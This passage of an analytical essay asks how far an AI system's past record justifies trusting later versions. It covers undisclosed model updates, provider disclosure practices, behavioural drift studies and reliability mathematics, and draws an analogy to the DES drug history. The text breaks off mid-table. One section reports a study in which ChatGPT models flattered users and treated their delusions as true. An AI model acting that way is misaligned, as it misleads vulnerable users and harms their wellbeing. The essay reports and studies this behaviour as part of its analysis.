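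Two customers can also use the same model name on the same day and get different systems. Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with default content filters that OpenAI's own API lacks. Together AI and Groq both host the same open model from OpenAI, but only Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it stores the weights. Hatherley describes a possible case in which two hospitals start with identical diagnostic systems and each retrains its copy on its own patients. A doctor who works at both could then get different diagnoses for the same symptoms, so a good record at one hospital may be weak evidence about the copy at the other.

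### What the providers disclose

A *silent update* is a change to a deployed system that materially affects its behaviour and that the provider does not publicly disclose. Abraham and Bucknall built the Silent Updates Scorecard to measure how much an outsider could find out, because they had no access to the providers' servers and could not count silent updates directly. The Scorecard covers seven hosts that serve other developers' models and nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21.

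One person scored the companies on 29 questions, using public documents and ordinary API access, and linked each score to a quoted passage or response. The other author then audited the evidence without rescoring the companies independently. Where all nine companies scored zero on a question, the pair searched for a counterexample before accepting the result. Some of the main counts were:

| Practice | Companies out of nine |
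|---|---|
| Puts versions or dates in model identifiers | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can request | 5 |
| Publishes a list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated for safety | 1 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the served system is the one it evaluated | 0 |

A second rater might have disagreed about some of the 29 questions, but these counts mostly concern plain facts, such as whether a list exists. Anthropic is the one company that names the snapshot it evaluated, but Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit. Some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 is more typical. It gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't match them to the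 API's dated snapshots, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07.

The zero in the last row means that outsiders have to trust a company's claim that it serves the system it tested. When the API returns a dated model name, that name comes from the provider, and no public mechanism shows that the weights, instructions and filters behind it match the ones in the safety report. The zero doesn't show that any company serves a different system from the one it tested.

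This gap weakens published test results more than the clinic's own record. The clinic's 300 outcomes came from whatever system the provider actually served, so nobody has to connect them to a report. The doctor's difficulty is confirming that the provider still serves that system. If the clinic's software requests a dated snapshot, the provider's documentation gives her some assurance about the model, but little about the rest of the system. A patient who asks the public chatbot at home has even less assurance. None of the seven companies to which the question applied disclosed which dated snapshot its chatbot was using.

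DeepSeek has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024, but its release notes show that the name covered ten successive releases over nineteen months. DeepSeek announced these updates, so they were not silent, and a careful user could have divided the record at the right dates. But a doctor who collected a year of outcomes under that name without reading the notes would have combined results from about six releases while thinking she was studying one system.

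### Identical patients, different diagnoses

A doctor can know when a system was updated without knowing what the update changed. Hatherley describes a doctor who enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system, accepts the diagnosis and acts on it. After the system is updated, the doctor enters the details of a second patient, whose symptoms and history match the first patient's in every relevant respect, and the system gives a completely different diagnosis.

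She can't tell why the answer changed, a problem Hatherley calls update opacity, so she doesn't know whether the update corrected a mistake or introduced one. The newer version may be worse, because adding training data sometimes lowers a model's accuracy, either overall or for the group it already served worst. Even training on the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model.

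Update opacity adds a problem even if the doctor never knew the reasons for the system's diagnoses and relied on them because they had usually been right. That record belongs to the old version, and to apply it to the new one she has to assume that the two are alike in the respects that matter. If she could see that the update had changed only how the system handles antifungal drugs, she could keep the old record for every patient who doesn't take one. Because she can't see what changed, she doesn't know which outcomes to discard.

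Part of the record may also belong to the doctor, who has learned when to rely on the system and when to overrule it. Hatherley cites research by Bansal and colleagues which found that people and systems working together did much worse after an update until the users adjusted. A hospital whose patients did well under the old version had a good record for that version used by those doctors. After an update, results can get worse for a time even if the new version makes fewer mistakes when tested alone.

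Hatherley considers the objection that this holds AI to a double standard, since human experts change their minds too. A patient may ask a specialist the same question two years apart and get contradictory answers, and doctors follow revised treatment guidelines without always knowing why the committee revised them. He first answers that unexplained changes cause trouble wherever they happen. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, advice to hospital staff on protective equipment changed often and without clear reasons, which left many doctors confused and distrustful. He then gives several reasons to worry more about AI. A human expert can explain why she changed her mind. Small updates to a model can change some of its answers dramatically, while people's opinions tend to be steadier. Users are also prone to accept an automated system's output, and one update can affect millions of decisions at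 once.

The first of these reasons is weaker than it was when the typical medical AI system gave only a label and a score. A doctor can now ask a language model why its recommendation differs from last month's and get a fluent answer. But unless the system can consult the old version, that answer is a guess, as people's accounts of why they changed their minds sometimes are too. The steadiness of human experts seems the better reason. A cardiologist who changes her view of one drug still has the same training and habits in everything else, so most of what her patients have learned about her still applies. When a provider retrains a model to fix its advice on one drug, patients can't assume that nothing else changed.

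The European Union's AI Act, which Ferrario and Hatherley examine, offers one way to decide whether a system is still the same after a change. Providers must assess each high-risk system against the Act's special requirements before sale. They must assess it again after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that alters the system's purpose or affects its compliance. Smaller changes leave it the same system in law. Ferrario and Hatherley note that some of these can still affect how far users should rely on the system, for example when retraining makes it less accurate for one group of patients. A doctor deciding which past outcomes to count therefore needs finer distinctions than the Act makes.

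### When the new version is probably better

If the provider has good grounds for thinking that a new version is at least as reliable as the old one, some of the old version's track record should count in the new version's favour. Discarding the whole record at every update would therefore be too strict. *Carry-over* is the share of the old record that may count as evidence about the new version.

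Regulators already allow something similar. In the United States, a medical device can get simplified approval if its manufacturer shows that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and French railway law requires that a change leave safety "at least equivalent". In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) found that nobody seemed to have worked out mathematically what such claims of equivalence justify. They worked it out for a simple case, in which the new system does the same job in the same surroundings, as when a nuclear plant replaces its protection software.

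Suppose an assessor knows that the old system fails once in 1,000 demands, and is 90% confident that the new one fails no more often. She has no view on how much better or worse it might be. The most cautious assumption is that the new system is exactly as good as the old one if it is no worse, and fails every time if it is worse. Its expected failure rate is then

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009

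That is about 10%, a hundred times the old rate, and nearly all of it comes from the one-in-ten chance that the replacement was a mistake. It is unrealistic to assume that a bad update would fail every time, but milder assumptions have a similar effect. If a worse version would fail once in 20 demands, the expected rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.6%. This is still six times the old rate, and about 85% of it comes from the chance that the replacement was a mistake.

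An old system's record of one failure in 1,000 does not, without further evidence, support claiming the same rate for its successor. The assessor would have to be certain that the successor is no worse. Even then, she could not claim a lower rate, because the successor might be no better.

A few good outcomes from the new version rule out the most extreme possibilities. In the next example, the assessor is only 99% sure that the old system failed no more than once in 1,000 demands. The two middle columns use the method of Littlewood and colleagues to give the highest expected failure rate for the new system that is consistent with her beliefs. For comparison, the last column excludes the old record and uses a flat prior, which gives an expected failure rate of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* successes.

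| Good outcomes from the new version | 10% chance that it is worse | 1% chance that it is worse | Old record ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 2.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.17% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.101% | 0.100% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.100% | 0.010% |

The comparison is rough, because the middle columns assume the worst and the last one doesn't, but it shows when carry-over is useful. After ten good outcomes, the old record and the amount of doubt about the update both make a large difference. After 1,000, the new version's own record supports about the same claim without the old one.

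The cautious figures have stopped improving by 10,000 good outcomes. The assessor has said only that the old system probably failed no more than once in 1,000 demands, and that the new one is probably no worse. The most cautious reading of those beliefs is that both systems fail exactly once in 1,000 demands, and a long run of successes can't exclude it. To get a lower figure, she needs a reason to think the old system failed much less often than that. For instance, if there were an even chance that it never failed, 10,000 good outcomes would lower the figure in the second column to 0.0037%.

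Littlewood and colleagues also warn that reusing beliefs about the old system as the prior for the new one looks cautious but is too optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. Suppose she thought the old system was equally likely to be perfect or to fail half the time. If she carries those beliefs over, ten successes in a row nearly rule out the bad possibility and lower the expected failure rate to 0.05%. But the engineers may have partly repaired a bad system, so that it now fails one time in ten. That would make it harder to tell apart from a perfect system, because it would have a 35% chance of passing ten tests. If this is what a bad old system would have become, the expected failure rate after ten successes is 2.6%, about fifty times higher.

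For AI systems, the hardest part is justifying confidence that the new version is no worse. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that 50% confidence would be cautious when programmers have fixed a bug, because fixes help more often than they harm. They also point out that a component can be more reliable by its own specification and still make the whole system less reliable. For example, a new model might score higher on every medical exam but write doses in a format that the clinic's prescribing software misreads.

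A single failure rate can also hide a decline on one kind of question. The invented diagnostic system was right about 873 of 900 patients with the common form of a disease and 77 of 100 with the rare form. Suppose that after an update it is right about 891 and 67. Its total has risen from 950 to 958, so a provider could truthfully announce that the new version is better. But it is clearly worse for patients with the rare form, and the old version's record would lead them to trust it too much. The assessor needs confidence in the update for each kind of question, which a higher overall score doesn't provide.

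The same mathematics applies when the software stays the same but its surroundings change. The assessor then has to be confident that the new surroundings are no more demanding than the old ones. Littlewood and colleagues cite the Ariane 5 rocket, whose engineers wrongly assumed this.

### Changes a cook can see

A cook who shortens her recipe usually knows it, because she soaks the root herself. If she cuts the soaking time from four days to two, she can say which meals came before the change and which came after. Her neighbours probably still soak it for four days, so anyone who becomes suspicious can compare the two households. By contrast, users of a model alias may all move to a new model at once, and if the provider withdraws the old snapshot, no one is still using the old model for comparison.

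People can see a change without understanding its effects. The Mozambican families who cut the drying short in 1981 knew they had done so, and that didn't protect them from konzo. But an investigator could at least ask them what they had done differently that year. If asked the same thing, the doctor may have no answer, because she did nothing differently.

Traditional cooks face hidden changes too, as when a drought makes the root more poisonous. A family that buys its flour at a market is even more like someone using an AI system. The flour looks much the same whether the seller dried it for three days or one, and the family can't infer from years of good meals from that stall which kind they have just bought.

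## How much AI behavior changes between versions

A doctor who can't see what an update changed in an AI system can ask it the same questions before and after the update and compare the answers. *Behavioral drift* is a measured change over time in a system's answers to the same questions. Researchers have found that the effect of an update can range from almost no change to a reversal of most of a system's verdicts.

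### Telling drift from noise

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, even if the model hasn't changed. To measure drift, researchers therefore put a fixed set of questions to one version several times to see how much its answers vary. Then they put the same questions to a different version, or to the same one at a later date, and check whether the answers differ by more than that variation.

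In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) compares repeated runs to weighing the same object twice to test a scale, and complains that most studies of drift lack this kind of error analysis. He imagines a study in which a model's rate of harmful answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. Even with independent answers and a perfect grader, researchers would need about 4,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If they collected 200 and saw no change, they would have learned very little. Kaplan wants anyone who reports "no change" to state how large a change the test could have missed.

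Kaplan also checked whether his method could detect changes he had made himself. He trained two small open models further on medical advice, varying the share of it that was subtly harmful. Llama 3.1 8B behaved worse as the share rose. Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, showed no effect when three-quarters of the advice was harmful and changed visibly only at 90%. But when Kaplan switched off its reasoning, the same trained model got steadily worse as the share rose. A clinic that tests a system with its reasoning on could therefore miss a change that appears later, when someone shortens the reasoning to save money. Kaplan caused these changes deliberately, so his results don't show how often providers' updates have such effects.

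### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known study of drift, Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 prime numbers was prime. It was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. This change was far too large to be noise, because when the researchers asked the same version again, its answers differed at rates of only 2.8% and 7.0%, as Kaplan notes.

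*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023, AI Snake Oil) disputes the widespread conclusion that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics. The test behind that conclusion asked whether numbers were prime, and all of them were. The March version almost always guessed "prime", whatever the number, and the June version almost always guessed "composite". If each version had given its usual answer 97.6% of the time, both would have scored 50% on a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, the same as random guessing.

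Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a model can do from what it does in response to a particular prompt. They found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost any ability, although users might need slightly different prompts to get the same results. The study's finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% also doesn't necessarily show a loss of ability, because a change in formatting alone can stop correct code from running.

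Their criticism rebuts the claim that the June version was worse, but it doesn't help anyone who had relied on the March version's record. A user who had tested the March version only on prime numbers would have seen 97.6% accuracy and mistaken a habit of guessing for a skill. A company whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically had a problem in June even if the model could still program.

### Twenty models review the same papers

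In a much more careful study, *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (November 2026), Guo had twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Each model received the conference's review form and rated every paper from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). Guo counted a paper as acceptable to a model if the model rated it 3 or 4.

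In the largest comparison, two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus reviewed the same 183 randomly chosen papers. Opus 4.6, released in February, judged 62% of them acceptable, and Opus 5.5, released in September, judged 10% acceptable. The newer version rejected 95 papers that the older one had accepted. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 68% of 60 papers, and its successor, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, accepted 15%. Neither newer model accepted any paper that its predecessor had rejected.

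Random variation between runs is too small to explain the changes between versions. When Guo ran all four models a second time on a smaller set of 22 to 24 papers, the verdict changed on one paper for each Opus version, five for Gemini 3.8 Flash and three for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. On the same set, switching from the older version to the newer one changed 15 verdicts for Opus and 17 for Gemini.

Better instructions didn't help either. Guo told both Opus versions that the conference accepts about 30% of papers and asked them to rate accordingly, but the older one accepted 92% and the newer one 12%. Each model was given one paper at a time, so it couldn't track how many it had accepted.

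The rating scale made the verdicts easy to change. Human reviewers gave a 1 or a 4 in 12 of 72 reviews, while the twenty models did so in 2 of 475. Nearly every paper got a 2 or a 3, the scores next to the line between rejection and acceptance, so a modest change in severity could reverse the verdicts on a large share of the papers.

On the smaller set, human reviewers gave a 3 or a 4 in 31% of their reviews, compared with 82% for Opus 4.6 and 12% for Opus 5.5. By that standard, the older version was far too generous and the newer one too harsh, so the newer Opus is not necessarily the worse reviewer. The conference will announce its decisions on 16 December 2026, and until then nobody can say which version predicts them better. Guo has preregistered how to test the models' ratings and rankings against the decisions.

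### Harsher marking or better criticism

A reviewer first finds faults in a paper and then decides how much they matter. To find out which step had changed, Guo removed the scores and recommendations from the models' reviews and asked each version to rate the remaining critiques, including the other version's.

Replacing the older version's critiques with the newer version's lowered the share of papers rated acceptable by 35 percentage points for Opus and 51 for Gemini. The Opus result was the same when an OpenAI model rated the papers. One likely reason is that the newer Opus raised more objections. After Guo had a model rewrite the critiques in neutral language, those from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. An OpenAI model then checked the lists for 30 papers and found support in the text for 83% of the weaknesses listed by the newer version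 and 87% of those listed by the older one. If that check is roughly right, the newer version found about twice as many real faults.

The older Opus was also lenient relative to its own critiques. It accepted 65% of 79 papers in its full reviews, but judged 28% acceptable when given only its critiques, without the scores. For Opus 5.5, the figures were 14% and 7%.

The Gemini models changed differently. Guo also asked every model to estimate where each paper ranked among all submissions. Both Gemini versions accepted papers they placed above roughly the 60th percentile, but the older version placed the typical paper at the 75th percentile and the newer one at about the 57th. Opus's acceptance threshold rose between versions, from the 42nd percentile to the 52nd, and its estimate of the typical paper also fell.

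Someone who saw only the acceptance rate could not have told these changes apart. A conference that used Opus to flag weak papers might have received better criticism after the updates, but its old rule of flagging anything rated below 3 would have become useless. The rule would have flagged 4 of 22 papers under Opus 4.6 and 21 of 24 under Opus 5.5.

### Rankings hold up better than verdicts

The two Opus versions ranked papers in a fairly similar order but accepted very different shares of them. On 57 papers, their acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points, while their percentile estimates had a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. Two runs of the same version correlated more closely, at 0.94 for Opus 4.6 and 0.87 for Opus 5.5, so the updates changed the order somewhat.

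A conference could ask each version for its top 30% of papers and ignore the ratings. The two Opus versions would then agree on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 by chance. With the raw ratings, they agreed on only 32. Even so, each version would pick 17 papers, and only about 12 would be on both lists.

Not every update changed the verdicts. Guo's smaller set of papers shows what happened at each step of the Opus line:

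| Version | Share of papers judged acceptable | Verdicts changed since the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 82% | |
| Opus 4.7 | 46% | 8 down, none up |
| Opus 4.8 | 54% | 1 down, 3 up |
| Opus 5 | 17% | 9 down, none up |
| Opus 5.5 | 12% | 2 down, 1 up |

Two of the four updates account for nearly the whole fall. The size of the version step did not reliably indicate how much the model changed, since the seemingly minor update from 4.6 to 4.7 changed eight verdicts and the update from 5 to 5.5 changed three. Guo compared eleven pairs of successive models across all three companies. The acceptance rate fell by 25 to 71 points in six pairs and changed by at most 12 points in the other five. However, three of the six drops come from comparing Gemini 3.8 Flash with three different successors.

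A steady acceptance rate doesn't guarantee a steady ranking. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna gave the same verdict on every paper they both reviewed, but their rankings correlated at only 0.10. With about 24 papers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.5, and because both models gave almost every paper a 2, there may have been little ranking to preserve. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that rankings always stay the same between versions.

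The size of the drift also depends on the cases. The gap between the two Opus versions was 68 points on one set of papers, 44 on another, and 14 on a set of 21 papers from the previous year's conference. An update that barely affects one clinic could therefore badly disrupt a hospital that handles different cases.

### Different answers under the same name

In Guo's study, the models' names changed along with their verdicts, so a careful user would have known to check. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a reversal in a model whose name stayed the same. They had another AI model play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in long conversations with ChatGPT models. Graders counted harmful behaviour, such as flattering the user or treating a delusion as true, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

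Kirgis and colleagues tested the API's gpt-5-chat-latest in October 2025 and compared the results with those of an earlier project that had used the same 14 opening prompts in August. Harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one in August, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. The sample of 14 conversations is very small, and a different team ran the August test. But GPT-4o's results were roughly unchanged in the same comparison, so a difference in procedure is unlikely to have caused the reversal.

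That name is an alias, so OpenAI may have pointed it at a new model. The change was an improvement, and anyone who had rejected the model based on the August evidence would also have been relying on an outdated record. Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often on ChatGPT's website as through the API.

The most detailed evidence about ordinary chatbots comes from *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026). Twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 actions by American presidents from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country, and to rate 15 imaginary reforms. This produced 16,500 judgments.

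Most of the chatbots gave stable answers. For the Claude and Gemini chatbots, two runs on the same day differed by about 0.3 to 0.4 points on average, and answers given 25 days apart differed by about 0.5 to 0.6 points. Much of that increase appeared after one day, probably because Vasilyev shuffled the list of actions every day. Apart from two settings of the same Claude model, different chatbots asked on the same day differed by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which is generally more than one chatbot's answers changed over 25 days.

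But three of the services changed during the month:

- *Mistral* moved Vasilyev's account to a new interface on 27 September. He noticed little more than a renamed option, but the chatbot's average confidence fell from 4.1 to 2.9 on a five-point scale. On every day after the switch it was less confident than on any day before.
- *Claude Sonnet 5* gave a different date for the end of its training data on six days. On those days it also wrote longer comments and expected less from the reforms.
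- *Claude Opus 5* became markedly more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. At its highest effort setting, the share of actions that it scored as having no material effect rose from 2.5% to 14%. It went back to normal on the day of the release.

Vasilyev doesn't know what caused the two Claude changes. He picked out the five unusual Opus days by looking at the data, which makes chance patterns look more impressive than they are. To allow for this, he also compared all days before the release with all days after it, and found significant differences in 11 of 12 measures. The two effort settings also changed together, which suggests a common cause in the service.

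The Opus episode is troubling for anyone who keeps a track record, because it left no trace in the interface and then ended. A clinic that tested its system on one random day that month would have had a one-in-six chance of picking an unusual day. On any other day, it would have found the system steady.

### Can a pinned model change?

A customer who requests a dated snapshot should be protected from most of this. The clearest evidence that the protection is incomplete is a 2025 Anthropic report, cited in *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026), which described three bugs that had affected Claude Sonnet 4 without any change to the API. One of them misrouted up to 16% of requests.

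Evidence from outsiders is weaker. Chishti and colleagues tested 25 prompts by hand. A database function written by Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign of an unannounced change. But they report that answers to identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another, so a single failure could easily be ordinary variation.

In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) used a dated snapshot of GPT-4o to judge another model's answers and measured how strongly the judge's preferences on one type of task carried over to another. The carryover was strong in all eight runs in May 2026 and exactly zero in eight more in June. Liu calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. However, the requests went through a third-party service, and the carryover returned when Liu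 repeated the experiment through a different service on 27 June. A fault in the first service or in the experiment's own software could also explain the zeros.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) gives a better idea of normal variation. Huang sent thousands of prompts about moral dilemmas to three models, then sent the same prompts again days or weeks later. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time after two. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer only 85.6% of the time. The differences were probably noise, because its answers matched no better after three days than after two weeks. Its average position on the dilemmas barely moved, since changes in one direction cancelled changes in the other. Someone who saw the recommendation for one patient change could therefore mistake noise for a model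 update.

Huang also reports a case in which a model's behaviour changed while its identifier stayed the same, and treats the test date as part of what was measured. That seems sensible even for snapshots, although nobody has shown that they change often.

### Which answers will an update break?

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied six updates of small open models, looking for a signal that would show which answers an update was likely to make wrong. Users could then double-check those answers and trust the rest. Every update raised average accuracy across their tests, by between 4 and 29 percentage points, but also produced negative flips, cases where the old version was right and the new one is wrong.

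One question concerned a teacher with 5 classes on each weekday and 8 on Saturday, with 15 students in each class paying $15 apiece. The older model, Qwen2.5, correctly answered $7,425, but its successor, Qwen3, answered $2,925, which would be the total if there were only one weekday. In one set of programming problems, the older versions solved between 43 and 125 of those that Sheng and Lu analysed, and the newer versions failed on 10 to 17 of the problems the older ones had solved.

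Sheng and Lu tested several possible warning signs, including how confident the new version was and how much the two versions' probabilities for the same answer differed. They scored each sign by how often it ranked an answer the update had spoiled as riskier than one that was still correct, so a useless sign would score 0.5. For five of the updates, the new version's low confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 on one large multiple-choice test when the old answer was already known to be right, but only 0.59 to 0.63 without that knowledge. Comparing the two versions' probabilities helped more often with programming and harder mathematics, but no sign was best for every task or every update.

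On the multiple-choice test, the old version's low confidence was a fairly good predictor of which correct answers the new version would get wrong, but on the programming problems it was hardly better than chance. A user who had learned to rely on a system's confident answers could still get wrong ones after an update.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version. This gave a clear gain of 1.8 percentage points in one of the three cases they highlight. In the other two, it discarded roughly as many correct new answers as it recovered correct old ones. The models tested had 7 to 9 billion parameters and were far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Customers of those systems could hardly use most of the signs, which depend on probabilities and internal states that providers don't expose.

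### A better system and a worse team

Negative flips are more harmful when people have learned where a system goes wrong. In the 2019 experiment behind the finding Hatherley cites, Bansal and colleagues had people repeatedly choose whether to accept an AI system's recommendation, and the participants gradually learned when it tended to fail. The update that worsened their performance made the system more accurate, but the system then failed in different situations.

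Suppose a system recommends the right drug for 80 of 100 patients, and all 20 of its mistakes are for patients with kidney disease. A doctor who has noticed this decides those 20 cases herself, gets 18 of them right, and accepts the system's advice for everyone else. Together they choose the right drug for 98 of the 100 patients.

An update then corrects all 20 mistakes but introduces 10 new ones among the other 80 patients, so the system alone is now right 90 times out of 100, up from 80. The doctor still overrules it for kidney patients, where she gets 18 right, and accepts its advice for the others, where it is now right 70 times. Together they are right 88 times, down from 98 before the update.

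Bansal and colleagues proposed measuring an update's compatibility, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Here it is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. A provider could publish this figure alongside the new accuracy, and could also train the new version to keep compatibility high, though this may reduce accuracy somewhat. The doctor couldn't learn from the figure where the new mistakes are, but she would know that her old habits needed checking.

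### Which kinds of trust survive an update

The doctor has reason to believe that the new version is still generally competent. All six updates that Sheng and Lu studied raised average accuracy, and companies have an interest in not releasing a model that is worse overall. She can also give some weight to the new version's rankings. If the old version was good at telling which patients were more likely to bleed, the new one will probably rank them similarly, though Guo's results suggest that a noticeable share of the patients at the top of the list will be different.

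A clinic that uses an AI system to rate patients' bleeding risk should not carry over a cut-off from one version to the next. Suppose it phones every patient rated 7 or more out of 10. After an update, the number of patients rated 7 or more could fall from sixty to ten without any patient's health having changed. The clinic could keep phoning the same number of patients, choosing those with the highest new ratings, until it has enough outcomes to set a new cut-off.

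A user's knowledge of an AI system's weak spots is the least safe part of her trust to carry over to a new version, because updates are often meant to fix known weak spots. It is also the part that took longest to build, since she learned it from failures, and a good system doesn't fail often.

She can quickly get some of it back by saving 100 past cases in which she knows the outcome and the old version chose well, then rerunning them after each update. If an update spoils 5% of such answers at random, she has a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one failure, but if it spoils 1%, the chance is about 63%. She would need to run each case several times to rule out random variation, and the check can't reveal a new mistake about a drug that none of those 100 patients took.

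## Harms that take longer to appear than a model's lifetime

Suppose the blood thinner that the system favours also weakens bones, and the fractures begin twenty years later. Even if the clinic scored every bleed correctly and every outcome came from the system in use today, its record would contain nothing about the fractures. Premise 6 requires a record long enough to show the harms that matter. The length needed depends on their *latency*, the time between acting on an answer and when its harm or benefit appears.

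### A billion users in the first year

Suppose that *N* people act on the same bad advice at about the same time, and that it eventually harms a share *p* of them. If *F*(*a*) is the fraction of those harms that appear within *a* years, the number that have appeared by then is

*N* × *p* × *F*(*a*)

A popular system has a very large *N*, but *F*(*a*) rises only with time. With a billion users and a *p* of 1%, the advice will eventually harm 10 million people. The table shows how many of these cases could be counted at different times. In the middle column, every harm takes exactly 20 years to appear. In the last column, the delays vary around an average of 20 years, with *F*(*a*) = 1 − e^(−*a*/20), so some harms appear early and others very late.

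| Years since the advice | Fixed delay of 20 years | Varying delay, 20 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 490,000 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.2 million |
| 19 | 0 | 6.1 million |
| 20 | 10 million | 6.3 million |
| 40 | 10 million | 8.6 million |

If harm appears only after a fixed delay of more than a year, adding users does not help detect it in the first year, because each user's chance of showing harm by then is zero. A clean first year is therefore equally likely whether the advice is harmful or harmless, so it is not evidence either way.

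If the delay varies, about 5% of the harms appear in the first year, and whether anyone notices depends on how common the same harm is anyway. Suppose 1% of people break a bone of this kind every year. A billion users would have 10 million fractures without the bad advice and about 10.5 million with it. Chance alone would change that count by only a few thousand, so it couldn't explain the increase. But an ageing population or better scanners could also raise the count by 5%, and to rule those out, someone would have to compare the users with similar people who hadn't followed the advice. If the harm were instead a disease that normally strikes one person in a million each year, the number of cases among the billion users would rise from 1,000 to nearly half a million, which nobody could miss.

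So a huge number of users helps when some of the harm appears early and looks unusual. In the rule of three, *F*(*a*) works like the share of failures that the clinic hears about. If someone recognized every case, a year with no cases under the varying delay would limit *p* to about 2% with 3,000 patients and to about 1 in 16 million with a billion. But people who don't yet know about a harm don't know its delay either.

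### DES

Doctors in the United States prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen, to pregnant women from 1940 to 1971, hoping it would prevent miscarriages. The National Cancer Institute, in *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer*, estimates that 5 to 10 million Americans were exposed, counting both the mothers and their children.

According to UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* (2018), advertisements in medical journals claimed that DES, combined with certain vitamins, could prevent miscarriage and premature labour 96% of the time, and recommended it "for routine prophylaxis in ALL pregnancies". A record like that is easy to achieve because most pregnancies go well without any drug. In 1953 William Dieckmann of the University of Chicago published a randomized trial that found no benefit. Prescriptions declined, but doctors kept using DES to prevent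 miscarriage, and ten years later the National Academy of Sciences still rated it "possibly effective".

In 1966 doctors in Boston began to see young women with clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina. Massachusetts General Hospital had never recorded a vaginal cancer in a woman under 50. Arthur Herbst, a gynaecologist there, and his colleagues interviewed the patients' mothers. One mother said she had taken a drug called DES while pregnant and wondered whether it was linked to the cancer.

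Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971), in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, then studied eight patients. They matched each patient with four women without the cancer, born at the same hospital within five days of her, and asked all the mothers about smoking, X-rays, earlier miscarriages and drug use. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, and the difference from the comparison group was far too large to be chance. The Food and Drug Administration soon warned doctors against giving DES to pregnant women, but doctors in Europe kept prescribing it until 1978.

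Finding the link had taken 31 years, even though millions of women had used the drug. When Dieckmann published his trial, the oldest exposed daughters were about 12 and nearly all the cancers were still to come, so even a trial a hundred times larger would not have shown them. But his trial found that the drug did no good, which was reason enough to stop using it when its risks were unknown. If doctors had stopped then, they would have prevented much of the harm before anyone knew about it.

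Researchers found the cancer because it was so unusual in young women. About 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters developed it, roughly 40 times the usual risk. A single hospital could easily have missed it. Herbst and his colleagues looked at the records of one hospital that had treated 675 women with DES. Those women would have had about 340 daughters, among whom about a third of a case would be expected, and the researchers found one case.

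The more common harms were harder to detect. Among exposed daughters, 33% had fertility problems by the age of 45, compared with 15% of other women, so DES caused infertility in about 180 times as many of them as it gave the cancer. A doctor with an infertile patient had no particular reason to suspect a drug her mother had taken. Researchers measured the difference only after the cancer led them to follow exposed daughters and compare them with other women.

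It was hard to tell whether DES had raised the risk of common cancers. A National Cancer Institute study followed 4,500 exposed daughters from 1978 to 1992 and found three cases of clear-cell cancer but no increase in any other cancer. In 2006 an American study found about twice the usual risk of breast cancer after age 40, while a European study in 2010 found no difference. The drug may have raised the risk only for some years in middle age, and the National Cancer Institute study ended too soon to show this.

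### How long a model stays in service

AI companies replace their models much faster than DES revealed its harms. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives a retirement date for each dated snapshot, and OpenAI publishes a similar list of models it is about to shut down. Counting from the date in each model's name gives these service lives:

| Company | Dated snapshots | Shortest | Median | Longest |
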